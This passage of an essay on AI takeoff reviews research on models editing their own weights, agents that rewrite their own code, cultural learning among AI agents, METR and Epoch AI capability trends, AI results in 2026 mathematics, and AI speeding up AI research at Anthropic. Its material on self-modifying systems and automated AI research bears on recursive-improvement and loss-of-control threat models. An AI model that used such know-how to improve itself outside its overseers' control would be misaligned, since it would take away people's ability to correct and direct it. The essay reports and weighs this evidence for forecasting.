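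Researchers at Georgia Tech tested whether models could take in news without a new pretraining run. According to Inc. Russia, they invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including a football World Cup that Brazil wins, so that no model could already know the answers. Their method, Synapse, uses a second model to write news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, then trains the first model on them. One of Google's Gemma 3 models answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% under a rival method. Meta's Llama 3.1 gained less, from 63% to 74%. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane, for which an ordinary database search did better.

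In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) removed the training procedure altogether. They gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and to graded answers to practice math problems. The model looked for the causes of its errors, changed some of its weights directly and tested the result. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

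The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model submitted an edit in only three of eight such sessions. Three smaller models in the same family made no edit or damaged themselves. The ability to change its own weights therefore seems to appear only in a sufficiently capable model, which mildly supports the idea of thresholds. But each session began from the original weights, so the model's gains didn't accumulate, and it was still in the same position as Pope's animals.

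By late 2026, companies were selling memory that accumulates outside a model's weights, and researchers had several ways to add new knowledge to the weights themselves. No published result combines broad learning on the job with pooling what many copies learn, which Patel's argument requires. The existing results do support his prediction that imperfect versions would come first.

### Culture among machines

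Letting artificial learners pass on what they know is a direct way to test whether AI could repeat the human jump. Cook and colleagues did this in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), using small neural networks and reinforcement learning. In one task, an agent had to visit several goals on a grid in the correct order, which it could discover only by exploring. A new agent could watch one from the previous generation while also exploring for itself.

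The researchers tried two kinds of inheritance. In one, agents carried discoveries forward in short-term memory, with no change to their weights. In the other, each generation started with fresh weights and trained alongside a fixed copy of its predecessor. In both, a series of generations outperformed a single agent with the same total experience.

The results depended on the balance between copying and exploring. Agents trained with an almost perfect demonstrator came to rely on it too much, while those trained with a very unreliable one learned to ignore it. The experiment shows that artificial agents can accumulate culture under suitable conditions. But Cook and colleagues created those conditions, and the tasks had a best possible solution, so the agents could not have improved forever.

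Language models can pass on advice in words. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play a game in which each could give away part of its money and the recipient received twice the amount. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and much richer, while groups that ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. All groups inherited strategies under the same rules, so whether culture accumulated depended on the model. This is some evidence against the view that culture needs only a channel between generations to accumulate, although a game about generosity doesn't measure technical skill.

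In 2025 several groups tested whether written lessons help AI agents with practical tasks. *ReasoningBank*, by Ouyang and colleagues, describes an agent that judges its own attempts, writes short lessons from its successes and failures, and looks up the relevant ones before a new task. In a test of tasks on websites, this raised the success rate by about five to eight percentage points, depending on the underlying model.

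*Agentic Context Engineering*, by Zhang and colleagues, shows how such a tradition can collapse. In one trial, a model repeatedly rewrote its own notes, which grew to about 18,000 tokens and helped it reach 66.7% accuracy. At the next rewrite, it condensed them to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by adding and correcting separate items instead of rewriting everything. On agent tasks, their method beat strong alternatives by about 11 points on average. A computer can copy a file perfectly, but a model can still damage its knowledge whenever it summarises, so accurate transmission seems to matter for machines too.

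Agents can also inherit better tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which another research group introduced in 2025, starts with a simple programming agent that rewrites its own code. The system tests each new version and keeps working ones in an archive, where any of them can be used to produce more versions. The share of real software problems that the best version could fix rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, much as human brains did while people went from stone blades to steel. When the researchers removed the archive and let the system build only on its latest version, it improved far less.

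In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new agent learns only from its own line of ancestors. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng and colleagues (2026) let several parents share their experience with a group of offspring. Their best agent fixed 71% of problems on a similar test, compared with 57% for an earlier method that kept the lines separate. This suggests that pooling experience helps, though modestly in this case, and agrees with Enquist and colleagues' finding that skills survive more easily when learners have several cultural parents. However, a test with a fixed set of problems can't show whether the agents would keep improving on harder ones, and Morgan and Feldman think this ability to keep improving is what sets human culture apart.

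## Whether AI progress has come in jumps

Soares expected AI abilities to generalise suddenly, Christiano expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly, and Pope expected a sharp speed-up only from AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own data. By late 2026, the record of AI progress was long enough to compare with these expectations.

Setting aside the hominid variation argument, AI Impacts saw little reason to expect a jump in AI, because single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are so rare in other technologies. It said it would change its mind if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. The candidate at the time was AlphaZero's ability to learn several board games with the same method, but AI Impacts hadn't checked whether anyone had put much effort into that before.

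### Emergent abilities

An early dispute about jumps concerned the effect of making language models larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models score close to zero and large ones suddenly do well. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 rarely added three-digit numbers correctly, while the largest usually did.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting a ten-symbol answer entirely right is *p*¹⁰:

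| Chance of getting one symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved much more smoothly. But a sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the correct answer, so the model's usefulness can jump even if nothing inside it changed abruptly. Both sides of the argument about evolution can accept this, since Pope can point to the smooth improvement of the learner, and Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the abrupt improvement in what it can do.

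### Time horizons and the capabilities index

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with more practical meaning, the 50% time horizon. It times skilled people on software tasks, then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people.

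In January 2026 METR (2026) published revised estimates from a larger set of tasks:

| Period | Time for the longest horizon to double |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

Progress seems to have sped up, although part of the apparent speedup depends on which tasks are used to measure it. The older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

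None of this comes near a discontinuity of ten years. At one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would double 18 to 19 times in ten years, growing by a factor of about 400,000. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was a little over five hours. A ten-year jump from there would have produced a model that could do tasks that take one person about a thousand working years. The next version, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, a gain equal to seven to eight months of progress at the 2019–2025 rate. Because the field already moves this fast, AI Impacts' threshold would miss some changes that most people would call enormous.

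The estimates are also rough. The range for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to about twelve, so its successor's whole gain could be measurement error. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that, as of October 2026, the newest leading models were missing from the published series. The best-known record of steady progress therefore provides little evidence about the period when the most surprising results appeared.

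Epoch AI's capabilities index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score rose from 132.3 in May 2024 to 142.3 in December, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. The old rate would have produced about 4.5 of those ten points. The other 5.5 equal about eight months of progress at that rate, though individual scores are uncertain by several points.

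Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures. On three of them, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Ngo had described how an insight that made better use of growing computing power could produce this pattern, with a modest gain at first and a faster trend from then on.

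Models have improved more slowly when they can't reason in writing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without letting them write out any working. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and time horizons under this condition had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Most of the recent acceleration in time horizons seems to have come from how models use the time and text they have before answering.

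These graphs may not show the speed of progress. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that nobody has a scale on which each additional unit means the same amount of extra ability. On METR's scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all previous progress combined if measured in hours, but would be ordinary if measured in the logarithm of hours. Epoch AI's index has the same problem, because its spacing depends on an assumed mathematical curve. Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time, so a change in benchmarks might explain the 2024 acceleration on both measures. These are strong objections to precise claims about acceleration, though they mostly don't affect how the models rank.

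### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best candidate for a real discontinuity. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* recounts that AI still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 was solving problems meant for top experts. AI systems then moved on to problems that no human had solved. In February 2026, Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* reported that AI had helped to settle around 100 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of this help was finding existing solutions, but at least two proofs were original. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946.

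The pace then increased again. In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, after 88 hours of work. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) describes the next release, on October 6, in which the same model resolved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had set it. The release included a major advance towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

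How abrupt this was depends on the measure. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. The best score went from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. But percentages exaggerate change in the middle of the range and hide it at the ends. Log-odds, which Epoch AI's index also relies on, correct for this:

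log-odds = ln(share solved / share not solved)

| Date | Share solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 2% | −3.9 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 |

The log-odds rose by 3.5 in a little over a year, then by 3.2 in about nine months. On this scale progress was somewhat faster in 2026 but didn't jump. The forecasts were badly wrong mainly because progress had been fast for some time and most people expected it to slow down.

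Counting solved problems gives a very different result. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of Erdős's 1,179 conjectures, about 9%, were marked as solved on a public list in the 20 months between January 2024 and August 2025, although people had solved some of them years earlier. OpenAI's model resolved the same share of its 4,000 problems within weeks. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that its solutions covered 90 of the top 500 open problems on one ranking. By AI Impacts' method, that alone would be a jump of more than ten years if mathematicians had been solving fewer than nine such problems a year. This seems likely, because many of them had stumped experts for decades.

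A single model produced all of these solutions, so they can count as one advance. People had also already been paying attention to the measure. This looks like the kind of evidence AI Impacts asked for, and it should raise expectations of further jumps.

This doesn't show that the models' underlying ability jumped. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will succeed on about 1.2% of such proofs, or 46 out of 4,000. If its reliability rises to 89% a step, it will succeed on 9.7%, or about 390. Open problems are also the ones people have tried and failed to solve, so many may lie just beyond human ability. A model that passes that level could solve many of them in quick succession.

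This finding fits Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 account of hominids, in which gradual improvement led to an abrupt difference in results. It also fits Pope's distinction between a learner's smooth improvement and what it achieves. It fits less well with Christiano's general rule, because developers were trying to improve mathematical ability and the number of solved problems still jumped. But his forecast was about usefulness across the economy, and solving famous problems is a small part of that.

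### Beyond problems that a computer can check

In January 2025 Byrnes noted that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture, which fit his view that language models could add only a little to human knowledge. The results of 2026 count against that view, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's model mostly worked from a single prompt and used an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution. It evidently didn't need the month of accumulated work that Byrnes imagined for his locked-in mathematicians.

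The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week after the unit distance result, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. Kulveit's picture of culture as a search predicts that one discovery will make others easier to find, as happened here. But Byrnes can reply that people built on the AI's idea in this case, and that an AI that built on its own ideas could progress much faster.

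It is harder to tell how far the gains extend. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line. Programs can check these answers too, so automatic checking may matter less than whether developers have trained models for that kind of task. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

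METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons in other fields, but the lengths of the horizons differed widely. It expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Models also do worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the quality of the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Todd notes that neither GDP nor employment had shown large effects by October 2026, so Christiano's test of takeoff speed, which uses the growth of world output, does not yet show whether takeoff is slow or fast.

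So far, AI progress has looked more like uneven gains across many skills than the sudden general competence that Soares predicted. But Soares never said when this would happen, and uneven progress beforehand wouldn't rule it out.

### When AI helps to build AI

One of Pope's two routes to rapid progress is AI speeding up research. Between August and October 2026, METR researchers used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much this was happening at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

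Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

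Outsiders can't examine most of the case for this conclusion because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. The acceleration is also much less obvious from public models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could be consistent with one step up with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

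Employees' own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these informal polls very little weight, but even an accurate 12 would be compatible with a doubling. Suppose half the time a project takes is human work and half is waiting for experiments. If the human work goes 12 times faster and the waiting doesn't change, then:

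1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

The whole project finishes less than twice as fast. Pope's critics made the same point about experiments that take weeks, and it may be one reason very capable assistants haven't produced a much larger speedup.

The amount of code rose more steeply. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates in a note published by METR that, if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Mowshowitz also quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, which predicts that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 if the recent trend continues.

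A doubling in the rate of progress is an acceleration, not a discontinuity. After a year at double speed, a company is only one year ahead of its old trend, and no single advance need have put it there. What happens next matters more:

| Years since progress first doubled in speed | Lead over the old trend if the rate stays doubled | Lead if the rate doubles again each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
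| 2 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 3 years | 11 years |

In the last column, AI passes AI Impacts' ten-year mark within three years without any jump. AI Impacts anticipated this case, writing that a feedback loop wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that a fast enough loop would look much like one from outside. It was sceptical that AI would have such a loop, because feedback is common but rarely goes far enough to dominate. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the following 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this.

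These findings fit several positions. Christiano expected AI to be a mediocre researcher before it was a powerful one, and METR heard that AI was still speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Pope expected progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI contributed more than people did. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes about 40% of the current rate, so the point Pope described may be close. Yudkowsky and Soares had named AIs that build smarter AIs as a possible threshold. The findings weaken Byrnes's position least, because he expects sudden improvement in brain-like AI, which he treats as a separate case from language models.

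### Shulman's comparison

None of these trends has a close parallel in the human lineage. Carl Shulman argued in 2021 that AI systems were mastering a great deal of mathematics and language with far less computing power than a human brain. In many areas of sustained effort, AI had taken decades to cross the range of human competence. Shulman considered this significant evidence that AI would develop more smoothly than modern humans and their culture had. He also thought that a secret algorithm with no cruder predecessors would be a second miracle, arriving by coincidence just as AI began to speed up its own development.

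A commenter agreed that this was some evidence for smooth progress but denied that the systems of 2021 were early versions of a general intelligence. The commenter argued that GPT-3 could write about the physical world and AlphaZero could win at chess, but neither could reason about messy physical situations as a scientist does. The commenter expected a jump when a system first became able to do this at all. Another reader replied that GPT-3 and self-driving cars already reasoned about the world, but did it badly.

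The reply has become harder to defend since then. Language models now carry out long software projects, assist with most stages of AI research and solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and developers reached these systems through a long series of partial versions. The commenter had also doubted that AI would master one science after another, but in 2026 it came much closer to doing so, with mathematics far ahead. Running a laboratory or a company without human help is still a different kind of task, so the kind of leap the commenter described could still occur there. But unlike apes, which had never done even simple engineering, AI systems would begin that leap already able to do much of the reasoning involved.
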